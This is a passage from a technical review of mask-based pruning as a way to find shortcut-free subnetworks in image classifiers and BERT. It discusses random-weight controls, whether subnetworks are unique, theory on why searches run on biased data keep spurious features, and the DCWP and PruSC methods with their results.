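Masks over whole neurons are less powerful than masks over individual weights. For random networks with a single hidden layer, the paper proves that choosing neurons is about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training only the output weights, provided the network is wide enough. Neither method can efficiently approximate even one ordinary neuron, but a mask over weights can. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, but it suggests that masks over filters are less able than masks over weights to build something new.

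### Counting the choices

The number of yes-or-no choices in a mask roughly indicates how much the search could add. ResNet-18, which Nahon and colleagues used for photographs, has a first layer followed by four stages. The table lists the number of filters and weights, including the single-pixel filters on connections that bypass other layers.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Filters | Weights in the filters |
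|---|---|---|
| First layer | 64 | 9,408 |
| Stage 1 | 256 | 147,456 |
| Stage 2 | 640 | 524,288 |
| Stage 3 | 1,280 | 2,097,152 |
| Stage 4 | 2,560 | 8,388,608 |
| Total | 4,800 | 11,166,912 |

A mask over weights has about 11 million bits, and a mask over filters has 4,800. In the digit experiments, the labels of the 36,000 unbiased images hold about 120,000 bits, at 3.32 bits each. A mask over the small digit network's 531,210 weights has over four times that many bits, while a mask over its 240 filters could encode the labels of only about 72 images.

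Accuracy on held-out images rules out plain memorisation, but the search could still have written a new rule into the mask. The number of bits in the mask limits how detailed such a rule can be. If the search had been building a digit classifier from scratch, the weight mask should have done better than the neuron mask, because it has over 2,000 times as many bits. The two did equally well at 99% alignment, with 97.8% for weights and 97.6% for neurons, which is good evidence that the subnetwork existed beforehand.

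Cao and colleagues make a similar argument about BERT. A mask with only 72 gates, one per matrix, was enough for high accuracy on labelling parts of speech and on parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. A small added network needed about 20,000 bits to avoid a steep loss of accuracy. They trained a classification head on top of BERT for both methods, so the comparison is fair. But the search had more freedom than the mask's 72 bits, because a linear head for 17 parts of speech adds about 13,000 adjustable weights.

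### What random-weight controls found

The random-weight control is a more direct test, and Cao and colleagues ran it in two ways. They first reset BERT's layers to random values but kept its trained word embeddings, then reset the embeddings as well. The table gives the masked networks' scores out of 100. The last task is to find names of people, places and organisations.

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
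|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Resetting the layers lowers the parsing score by 33 points, so most of what the mask needs for that task comes from BERT's training. It lowers the part-of-speech score by only 6 points. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, and the embeddings alone can supply that information. Without this comparison, the part-of-speech score of 93.4 would have looked like strong evidence that BERT's layers encode grammar.

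Training a mask on the reset network also worked much less well here than training all its weights, scoring 54.3 on parsing compared with 79.1. Zhou and colleagues found almost no such gap on small images. How much a mask can build thus depends on the task and the network, so each study needs its own control.

*Break It Down* combines the control with a removal test. Its networks receive four images and pick the odd one out. In one task, three of the images show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks the rule. The researchers searched for a subnetwork that checks only whether one shape is inside the other. If the trained network handles the two conditions separately, that subnetwork should recognise "inside" but not "touching", and the network that remains after removing it should recognise "touching" but not "inside".

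The trained networks mostly showed this pattern. In untrained networks, the search also found subnetworks that could check one condition and not the other, but removing them had different effects. Removing the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet-50 left accuracy at chance on all tasks. In an untrained small BERT, the remaining network often did well on the condition that the removed subnetwork checked and badly on the other. For three combinations of network and condition in the main results, the trained networks did not differ significantly from random ones. One was counting shapes in a ResNet-50 trained on number and contact.

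An untrained network can therefore pass a sufficiency test, and even appear specific to one function, while failing the removal test. This is a problem for the searches in the previous section, because their main evidence is the accuracy of the subnetwork they keep.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used masks to find the weights that recognise one digit in networks that receive two. The masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, which supports using masks to study what networks learn in training.

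### The control a shortcut study needs

For a shortcut study, the random-weight control should use the same unbiased images, gates and penalties as the main search. The difference in unbiased accuracy between the two searches then estimates how much of the result depends on the network's training.

How well a search does on random weights depends on its settings. Zhou and colleagues had to use learning rates between 20 and 100 to train masks over random weights, because typical rates did not work well. *Break It Down* reused the settings chosen for its trained networks. This is the right way to test whether the same search could have built its result from random weights, but it may understate what a better-tuned search could build. A careful study would report results for both the reused settings and settings tuned for random weights.

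The sizes of the weights matter too. The random Wide ResNet-50 of Ramanujan and colleagues reached 73.3% when all weights in a layer had the same size and random signs, but 68.0% with weights from a normal distribution. Training changes the sizes of weights, so a mask might do better on a trained network for this reason alone. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would keep their sizes but destroy what the network had learned.

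An even closer control would be a network trained to name the background colour of images with random digits. It would have trained filters and a strong colour classifier, but its training would not have required it to learn shape. If a mask search turned this network into a good digit classifier, the same result in a biased network would be little evidence that the biased network had already learned shape.

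The shortcut studies provide mostly indirect evidence on whether the search finds a subnetwork or builds one. The most useful evidence comes from the networks that Nahon and colleagues stopped training early. In the least trained of these, their search found no subnetwork that classified digits better than chance, so it evidently could not build a digit classifier from barely trained weights. It might have done better with other settings or without the colour penalty, which may be too strong for a network that has learned almost nothing but colour.

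The networks trained at 99.9% alignment are a second indirect control, since they classify by colour alone. The search with unbiased images failed on these networks, and De Moura Matos and colleagues reached only 15.7% with biased images alone. Zhou and colleagues found a mask with 95.3% accuracy on plain digits in a random network with half as many weights, which casts doubt on De Moura Matos and colleagues' suggestion that a robust subnetwork may not exist in such a network. The failures are better evidence of a limit of the searches, which seem to need a network that has already learned something about shape.

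At 99.5% alignment, the vanilla model had clearly learned to classify by shape, since it classified at least 71% of the conflicting images correctly. The search therefore did not have to build a shape classifier, and it mainly reduced the influence of colour.

The control matters more for masks over BERT, because Liu and colleagues search for robust subnetworks among about 84 million weights, and a mask over reset layers can already do well on an easy language task. Repeating their search with BERT's layers reset would show how much of the robustness depends on pretraining. The same test would be informative for *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, which also trains masks over frozen pretrained weights.

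### Ordinary compression

Ordinary compression can easily make a network rely more on a shortcut. This counts against another possible explanation, that smaller networks have less room for shortcuts, because then almost any method of removing weights should help. For example, suppose someone compresses a network trained on Biased MNIST at 99% alignment and accepts a loss of up to five points of accuracy on similar data. The conflicting images make up 1% of the data, so the compressed network could get all of them wrong and stay within that limit. Its unbiased accuracy would then be at most 10%.

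Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that compression can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while reducing it much more on a small subset of images. Hooker and other colleagues (2020) found that under-represented groups bear a disproportionate share of the added errors. Removing weights is not helpful in itself, so an improvement on conflicting images must come from which weights the search removes.

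### Retraining the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues found on Waterbirds that retraining only the last layer of a biased network can make it much more accurate on rare groups. But this does not show that a separate subnetwork processes the core feature.

The tiny network from the first section illustrates the difference. If retraining changes its output weights to −1 for neuron A and 3 for neuron B, colour cancels out and the output is 5 × shape, although both neurons still respond to colour. Retraining the last layer can therefore completely remove the effect of colour on the output even when no neuron responds to shape alone.

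The Waterbirds experiment also needs a random-weight control. Béna and Goodman considered retraining the output layer to measure how well each half of their network recognised its own digit, but rejected the idea because it gave excellent accuracy even when the other weights were random. The neurons still carried enough information about the image for the new output layer to learn to recognise the digit. Béna and Goodman solved this by forcing the information through five neurons before the output. Random layers would presumably do far worse on photographs of birds than on digits, so this problem is less likely to explain the Waterbirds result.

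### More than one subnetwork

Even a subnetwork that passes all these controls may be only one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possible subnetwork. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

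They then tried to explain each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. A circuit had 536 valid explanations on average. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less of the network free for duplicates, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

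It is impossible to check every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues checked all of them in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation in their experiments.

There may be many valid subnetworks even though repeated searches by Csordás and colleagues on CIFAR-10 gave masks with an average overlap of 93%. All those searches used the same penalty and the same starting keep-probabilities, which may have biased them toward the same subnetworks.

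*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines the question in pretrained language models with one to two billion weights. The models answered questions with an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba as the hero of *The Lion King* before naming the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with values from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer to the correct one. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

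Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. One to eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. The count covers only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be other alternatives elsewhere in the model.

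An earlier experiment in the same paper shows a problem with deletion. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while deleting random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so deleting them removed a constant that the model relied on, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Masks also set parts of a network to zero, so a function can disappear because the remaining network lacks a constant input, even if the deleted part held no information specific to that function.

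Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. For them, any subnetwork that ignores the background colour is enough. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that a network stores shape in one place and colour in another. Researchers who study shortcuts could test that claim by excluding the weights of the first robust subnetwork they find and searching the rest of the network for a second one.

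## Theory: why a search on biased data keeps the shortcut

People who want to remove a shortcut usually have only the biased training data, so the mask search runs on examples in which the shortcut nearly always gives the right answer. Even if the network contains a robust subnetwork, the search may not favour it over one that uses the shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues analyse this problem in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, using a linear classifier simple enough to work out by hand.

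### A classifier with ten weights

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and one core feature $Z_0$ always equals it. There are also $D$ spurious features $Z_1,\dots,Z_D$. Each is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability $p$, independently of the others. In the training data $p$ is close to 1, and in the test data it is ½. A mask $m$ keeps or deletes the trained weights $w$, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score

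$$m_0w_0Z_0+\sum_{i=1}^{D}m_iw_iZ_i$$

Suppose the core weight is 1, there are nine spurious weights of 0.3, and $p$ is 0.95. The margin is the score times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. If $k$ of the nine spurious features conflict with the label, the full classifier's margin is 1 + 0.3 × (9 − 2k), or 3.7 − 0.6k, which is negative when seven or more features conflict. This happens in 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 of the 512 equally likely combinations in the test data, or 9%, but only about once in 39 million examples in the training data.

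Without the core weight, the classifier takes a majority vote of the spurious features. This vote is wrong for about two of the 60,000 training examples and for half of the test examples. With only the core weight, the classifier makes no errors on either set. The three masks therefore have almost the same training error, although their test errors are 9%, 50% and 0%.

A mask search minimises a loss rather than the number of errors. With two classes, the usual classification loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the answer is right. The table gives the average loss for each mask, first on the biased training data and then on data with random spurious features.

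| Weights kept | Training error | Test error | Loss, biased data | Loss, random spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.000003% | 9% | 0.035 | 0.390 |
| Nine spurious | 0.003% | 50% | 0.091 | 0.787 |
| Core only | 0% | 0% | 0.313 | 0.313 |

On biased data, the only perfect mask has the highest loss of the three. Its margin is always 1, while the full classifier's margin averages 3.43. More generally, for a linear model with a zero-one mask, minimising the loss leads to the core-only mask if and only if every other mask has a strictly higher loss (Zhou, 2022).

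In this example, a penalty of between 0.064 and 0.380 per weight makes the search keep only the core weight. The core weight alone lowers the loss by 0.380 compared with an empty mask, and adding a single spurious weight lowers it by only another 0.064. But this works because the core weight is more than three times as large as each spurious weight. If all the weights were 1 and $p$ were 0.99, keeping only the core weight would give a loss of 0.313 and keeping only one spurious weight would give 0.323, so a noisy search could easily pick the spurious weight.

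### The two theorems

Park and colleagues let the mask be random, as it is during a Gumbel-sigmoid search. The search keeps the core weight with probability $\pi_0$ and spurious weight $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The ratio $\alpha_i=w_i/w_0$ compares each spurious weight with the core weight. Theorem 1 gives upper bounds on the error, averaged over examples and masks:

$$\text{training error}\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\bigl(\pi_0+(2p-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i\bigr)^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right)$$

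$$\text{test error}\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi_0^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right)$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the average margin, in units of the core weight. A spurious feature adds $\alpha_i$ with probability $p$ and subtracts it with probability $1-p$, so it contributes $(2p-1)\alpha_i$ on average. The denominator measures how widely the margin can vary. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its average, and therefore how often the margin falls below zero. In the test data $2p-1$ is zero, so the spurious weights contribute nothing to the average.

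Raising any keep-probability lowers the training bound, but only raising $\pi_0$ lowers the test bound. Park and colleagues conclude that a search on strongly biased data tends to preserve both kinds of weight, which leaves an "unavoidable gap" between training and test.

Theorem 2 adds bias-conflicting data. A randomly chosen share $\phi$ of the spurious values now always conflict with the label, and the rest behave as before. The probability of agreement falls from $p$ to $p(1-\phi)$, so the training bound becomes

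$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\bigl(\pi_0+(2p(1-\phi)-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i\bigr)^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right)$$

As $\phi$ grows, the spurious weights contribute less. At $\phi=1-1/(2p)$, which is about 0.47 when $p=0.95$, the spurious features agree with the label half the time and the training bound equals the test bound. The theorem motivates the paper's algorithm, which gives more weight to examples likely to be bias-conflicting.

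### What the bounds can support

The theorems compare upper bounds on errors, and these bounds may be far from the errors themselves. In the ten-weight example, the sum of the squared ratios is 0.81 and the denominator is 4.24.

| Weights kept | Training bound | True training error | Test bound | True test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.008 | 0.00000003 | 1.25 | 0.09 |
| Nine spurious | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 2 | 0.5 |
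| Core only | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.25 or 2 gives no information. The proof uses a two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, although only one side matters. The one-sided version would halve every bound, but the test bound for the full classifier would still be 0.62, compared with a true error of 0.09. Even if all the spurious weights were zero from the start, the published test bound would be 0.27 for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

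A more basic problem is that the test bound in Theorem 1 is the same whether the mask keeps or deletes the spurious weights. The theorem therefore predicts no benefit from deleting them, although doing so removes all the test errors in the example. Theorem 2 has a similar limitation, because the added examples close the gap by raising the training bound without changing the test bound.

Park and colleagues' conclusion still holds for this model, and the exact losses support it better than the bounds do. When the spurious features are random, the core-only mask has the lowest loss of the three, even without a penalty. This holds generally because the loss curve is convex, so adding a random amount that averages zero to the margin raises the loss on bad draws more than it lowers it on good ones. However, the data must be close to balanced. In the example, adding one spurious weight to the core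 weight lowers the loss if the spurious feature agrees with the label more than about 55% of the time, so a search without a penalty would still keep some spurious weights at 60% agreement.

### Why training leaves spurious weights behind

The ratios $\alpha_i$ depend on how training went. Park and colleagues analyse gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, with unlimited data and the loss $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Each spurious weight levels off at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, while the core weight keeps growing, so the ratios eventually shrink to zero. In this ideal case the trained classifier ignores the spurious features and needs no mask.

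But the core weight grows only logarithmically. With nine spurious features and a $p$ of 0.95, each spurious weight levels off at 1.47. Solving the paper's equations from weights near zero shows that the ratio of each spurious weight to the core weight starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3 after roughly 200,000 units of training time. The core weight exceeds the sum of the nine spurious weights only after about a billion units. At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten steps, so this would take around ten billion steps, far more than anyone would use to train a ten-weight classifier.

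In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 epochs of training, Park and colleagues found that the average ratio rose towards 1 as $p$ increased from 0.6 to 0.99. The penalty on the number of weights works worst when the ratio is near 1, because the core weight no longer stands out.

A limited number of examples makes the problem worse. When a linear classifier can fit its training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows how a spurious feature can supply part of that margin and so reduce the weight that the other features need. In most samples of 10,000 examples from the ten-weight model, no example has more than four conflicting spurious features. A core weight of 0.9 and nine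 spurious weights of 0.1 then give every example a margin of at least 1. The squares of these weights add up to 0.90, compared with 1 for a core weight of 1 alone, so longer training on such a sample does not remove the shortcut.

### Sparsity in the right places

A proposition by Zhang and colleagues about sparse linear classifiers seems more encouraging. Their model is much like this one, with binary features and a core feature that determines the label. In it, a sparse classifier performs better than a full one when the correlation between the shortcut and the label changes, but only if the sparsity is in the "proper places".

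The ten-weight example shows how much depends on that condition. Keeping the core weight and any three of the spurious weights gives a test error of zero, because three weights of 0.3 add up to only 0.9, less than the core weight of 1. But deleting one spurious weight raises the test error from 9.0% to 14.5%. When six spurious features conflict with the core feature, their net contribution is −0.9 if there are nine spurious features in total, which the core weight can overcome, but −1.2 if there are eight, which it can't. So the proposition describes the advantage of a well-chosen sparse classifier, and a search that removes spurious weights one by one may raise the test error before lowering it.

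*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* argues against Zhang and colleagues' method of removing weights after training, because undetected spurious features can cause the search to discard core features. It proposes limiting the number of features throughout training so that the subnetwork can never include all the spurious ones.

A theorem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) makes the condition on sparsity precise for rules that use at most $k$ of $n$ features. Given enough training examples, every such rule that fits the training data also has a low test error, provided that all the features used by either the learned rule or the true one have the same joint distribution in the training and test data. All other features may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows with $k\log n$.

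The core-only mask meets this condition because its one feature behaves the same in training and test. If $p = 1$, every spurious feature equals the label in training, so a rule that copies one spurious feature is just as sparse and fits the training data just as well. But that feature always agrees with the core feature in training and only half the time in the test data, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a mask that keeps only the spurious feature, even though the mask is sparse.

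### When the task depends on the cue

In all the linear models, the core feature is enough to determine the label. Nahon and colleagues consider tasks where it is not, and argue that removing the spurious feature can then lower accuracy. In a blurred photograph, for instance, grass may be evidence that a brown shape is a cow.

They describe the model's reliance on the spurious feature by a number between 0 and 1, here called $\beta$, and the task's dependence on that feature by another number, $K$. The error caused by lacking the feature is

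$$\varepsilon=K(1-\beta)$$

They assume this formula and do not derive it, and also assume no errors unrelated to the spurious feature. A model that relies completely on the spurious feature classifies only the aligned examples correctly, so its accuracy is the aligned share $\rho$. A model that ignores the feature completely has accuracy $1-K$. Removing the feature therefore raises accuracy if $K$ is less than $1-\rho$ and lowers it if $K$ is greater.

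Whether removing the feature helps thus depends on the test data as well as the task. Suppose $K$ is 0.2 and there are ten classes. Removing the feature lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on data with 90% aligned examples, but raises it from 10% to 80% on data where the feature is random. Removing a shortcut can therefore look harmful on an ordinary test set, even though there is little reason to keep it if the correlation is likely to disappear.

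The equations are unreliable for models between the two extremes, because the probabilities they give for the possible outcomes of a conflicting example do not generally add up to 1. If $K$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, for example, the probabilities add up to 0.5.

The experiments on coloured digits do not test this argument, because recognising a digit never requires the background colour. Accuracy still fell when Nahon and colleagues strengthened the penalty on colour information, and it was already down to 93.7% at $\gamma = 50$, so the cause must lie in the network or the search. Colour and shape may share weights, or a strong enough penalty may lead the search to delete useful weights for a tiny reduction in colour information.

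### What the linear models leave out

In Park and colleagues' model, the nine spurious features conflict with the label independently, so all nine almost never conflict in the same example. The pixels of a coloured background, by contrast, share one colour, so they conflict together. If the nine features always conflicted together, and did so in 5% of the training examples, the full classifier would get all of those examples wrong. Its test error would be 50%, but its training loss would be 0.117, well below the core-only mask's 0.313. Minimising training loss would therefore favour keeping colour, even though colour causes training errors.

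Each feature in the linear model also has its own weight, which a mask can delete without changing the others. ReLU networks, whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, do not necessarily learn a separate weight for each feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn background features along with core features even when the background is unrelated to the label, and that linear networks in the same setting do not.

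The difference comes from which examples update a neuron. Suppose a core feature averages +0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, while a background feature averages +0.5 in both. For a neuron that supports the positive class, gradient descent adds inputs from that class to the weights and subtracts inputs from the other. In a linear neuron, the background parts cancel and the core parts add up. A ReLU neuron that is active only for the positive class gets no update from the negative class, so nothing cancels the background. If the background feature turns negative in the test data, it weakens the neuron's response to the core feature. Balancing the data, the remedy in Theorem 2, would not by itself prevent a neuron from mixing the two features, and a mask over neurons could not separate them.

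Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found much cleaner separation. They trained two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons on lists of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten inputs, and the spurious feature was the product of four others and agreed with the core feature 90% of the time. Late in training, the neurons fell into two groups, one with larger weights on the core inputs and one with larger weights on the spurious inputs. This task may encourage separation more than image tasks do, because a neuron that also puts weight on other inputs can compute little of a ten-way product. Still, the success of neuron masks on Biased MNIST suggests that colour and shape separate in a similar way.

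These networks also show how a feature's difficulty affects when a network learns it, which a linear model with equally simple features cannot show. In the ten-weight model, the core weight grows at least as fast as any spurious weight from the first step, whereas a network trained on coloured digits learns colour first by a wide margin. Qiu and colleagues found that networks learn the core feature later when the spurious feature is simpler or more strongly correlated, and that even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slows this learning considerably. With unlimited fresh data and a spurious correlation of 99%, their networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, but they kept the spurious neurons, whose output weights stayed largely stable. A mask search on a fully trained network can therefore still find a working shortcut to keep.

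Networks can also learn parts of the core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues observed this with staircase functions, which add up products of one input, two inputs, three inputs and so on, so that learning the simple terms helps with the harder ones. This overlap is a problem for methods that identify bias-conflicting examples by the mistakes of a briefly trained network, because they assume that the network has learned only the shortcut. In one of the counterexamples, these methods failed completely.

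## Searches that use only biased data: image classifiers

A mask search on biased data tends to keep the weights behind the shortcut in the linear models of the previous section, and also in image classifiers when the search minimises the ordinary loss. One example is Modular Risk Minimization, a method from Zhang and colleagues that finds a module and retrains it from its starting weights. In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park and colleagues reran the standard version, which uses only biased images, on Coloured MNIST with coloured digits. When 0.5% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut, the method's unbiased accuracy was 61.0%, slightly below the 62.4% of ordinary training.

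The procedure still did not overtake ordinary training when there were more conflicting images. With 5% conflicting images, both reached 95.2% accuracy. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, each was sometimes ahead, but always by less than two points. Pagliardini and colleagues saw the procedure fail when the shortcut was fully predictive, and they suggest that it needs a shortcut that is right only, say, 90% of the time.

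Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure to work with other training methods, such as IRM, and they report gains on several other tasks. Park and colleagues tested it with the ordinary loss, so their result is evidence against only that version. The search and the retraining both use biased images, so either could cause the failure. A variant that found its mask using Park and colleagues' own loss and then reset the weights did considerably better, so the search is at least part of the problem.

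### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

The method of Park and colleagues, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), tries to find the conflicting images and give them more influence on the mask. It does not need to be told the colour of any image. It has four steps:

1. Train a deliberately biased network and flag the training images that it misclassifies.
2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
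3. Train a mask over those weights, with extra weight on the flagged images and an added loss that draws images of the same class together.
4. Delete the weights whose keep-probability is at most one half, and fine-tune the rest with the same two losses.

The first step exploits the order in which networks learn. To keep the biased network from moving on to the harder images, it uses the generalized cross-entropy loss

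$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad q=0.7$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss equals the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. If the network is 90% sure of a seven in the usual colour, the factor is 0.93. For a seven in another colour, to which it gives only a 10% chance of being a seven, the factor is 0.20. Images that the network already gets right therefore dominate its training, and it continues to misclassify most of the conflicting ones.

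In the third step, the upweighting factor is 80. The hardest version of Coloured MNIST has 249 conflicting images among its 55,000. If the biased network flagged exactly those, and the search drew each one 80 times as often as any other image, they would make up 27% of the images it draws instead of 0.5%. Upweighting is the practical counterpart of adding conflicting data in the paper's second theorem.

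The added loss is a contrastive loss, which compares the network's internal representations of different images. The representation $z$ of an image is the output of the last layer before the class scores, scaled to length 1. For an image $i$ and a set $P$ of images with the same label, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

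The sum in the denominator runs over the other images in the comparison. Suppose a red seven has a similarity of 0.2 to a blue seven and 0.8 to a red three, and $\tau$ is 1. The fraction for the blue seven is 0.35 and the loss is 1.04. If a mask deletes weights that encode colour and the two similarities swap, the fraction rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.44.

DCWP applies this loss twice. It draws flagged images towards all images of their class, and the remaining images towards the flagged ones of their class. In the second case, the other unflagged images count only as comparisons, which stops the unflagged images from bunching together. Park and colleagues motivate the loss with their linear model. With nine spurious features that agree with the label 95% of the time, two training examples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity of 0.83. The figure for a training example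 and a test example is only 0.10, because they reliably share only the core feature.

DCWP uses a Gumbel-sigmoid mask over single weights, with a starting keep-probability of about 0.8. Unlike the penalty of Csordás and colleagues, its penalty as published is proportional to the absolute value of each logit, so it is smallest at a keep-probability of one half. It therefore pulls a useless weight towards the threshold but not past it. This makes the share of weights that DCWP removes, about 90% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, hard to interpret as a measure of how many weights the task can spare.

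The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent for ordinary training, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM) and DCWP.

| Conflicting share | Coloured MNIST: ordinary / MRM / DCWP | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary / MRM / DCWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62.4 / 61.0 / 93.4 | 22.0 / 23.9 / 35.9 |
| 1% | 81.7 / 80.4 / 96.0 | 28.0 / 27.8 / 41.6 |
| 2% | 89.3 / 89.3 / 97.2 | 34.6 / 33.5 / 49.0 |
| 5% | 95.2 / 95.2 / 98.0 | 45.7 / 47.0 / 56.2 |

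The gain on the hardest version of Coloured MNIST is 31 points, but all the DCWP figures are for fine-tuned networks, so they do not show how well the frozen weights work once the mask has removed the others. Park and colleagues' main evidence on that question is a two-dimensional map of the representations. Images cluster by colour in the trained network, but by digit after pruning and before any fine-tuning. This suggests that the mask removed much of the colour signal, though the map is much weaker evidence than an accuracy measurement would be.

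### How much of the gain comes from pruning

An ablation on Coloured MNIST with 1% conflicting images tests the parts of the method separately. Park and colleagues deliberately used a weaker optimiser for it, so ordinary training scores 43.1% instead of 81.7%. The columns list the losses used after the initial training.

| Network | Ordinary loss | With upweighting | With upweighting and contrastive loss |
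|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 43.1 | 73.2 | 79.3 |
| Pruned network | 50.3 | 84.8 | 88.0 |

With both losses in place, pruning raises accuracy from 79.3% to 88.0%, so a mask can improve on the losses alone. But the pruned network also went through a mask search of up to 2,000 steps with these losses. Unless the full network received as many extra steps, some of the 8.7-point gain may come from longer training on the flagged images.

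The lower left cell is the most informative about structure. Its mask came from a search with upweighting, but the network was fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, and its accuracy was 50.3%. In the cell to its right, where both the search and the fine-tuning used upweighting, accuracy was 84.8%. A mask chosen to favour shape therefore gives little protection if the remaining weights are fine-tuned on biased images with the ordinary loss.

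Worst-group accuracy on CelebA followed the same pattern. It was 47.0% after ordinary training, 67.9% with DCWP's losses but no pruning, and 79.3% with pruning.

DCWP depends on the flags, but it can still improve accuracy when they are fairly poor. Corrupted CIFAR-10 has 442 conflicting images when their share is 1%. DCWP's standard method flagged about 385 images, including three quarters of the conflicting ones. When Park and colleagues instead flagged images with an ordinary network stopped early, they found slightly more conflicting images, but only one in five of the roughly 1,800 flagged images was conflicting. Accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still well above the 28.0% from ordinary training. In Biased FFHQ, a set of face images, the task is to tell young from old, and gender is the spurious feature. The flags caught only about 30 of its 96 conflicting images, and accuracy on conflicting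 test images rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, a much smaller gain than on the digits.

### PruSC: clusters in place of mistakes

A method that flags misclassified images finds few when the network makes almost no mistakes on its training data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) faced this problem in *Out of Spuriousity*, where their network classified about 99% of its training images correctly. DCWP worked on this network only when given an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Their method, PruSC (Pruning Spurious Correlations), needs only the finished network.

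The method starts from the observation that images with the same spurious feature lie close together in the network's representation space. Le and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair on CelebA, then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide its representations into eight clusters. When they labelled each cluster with its most common gender, the label was correct for 97.3% of the images, although the network was trained without gender labels. The same procedure with hair colour gave 97.0%.

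PruSC then builds a small training set, typically a tenth the size of the original data, with the same number of images from each class. A class dominates a cluster if at least 90% of the cluster's images belong to it. An image in a cluster dominated by another class, such as a blond man among people with other hair colours, is likely to be a conflicting example. PruSC includes all such images, then fills the rest of each class with equal numbers of images from the clusters that class dominates and from the mixed clusters.

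The mask search adds a contrastive loss to the method of Csordás and colleagues. For each image, the loss pulls images of the same class from other clusters closer and pushes away images from the image's own cluster, whatever their class. If gender shaped the clusters, the loss favors deleting the weights that separate people by gender. PruSC then fine-tunes the remaining weights for a few epochs on the small balanced set, with the ordinary loss.

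Le and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, Waterbirds and photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. In the skin-lesion training set, 5,526 of the 11,840 benign cases have coloured patches stuck to the skin next to the lesion, and none of the 1,571 malignant cases do. A network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. To test for this, the researchers digitally added patches to photographs of malignant lesions. The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

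| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA | Skin lesions | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| DCWP | No | 73.2 | 45.1 | 66.4 |
| PruSC | No | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 88.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
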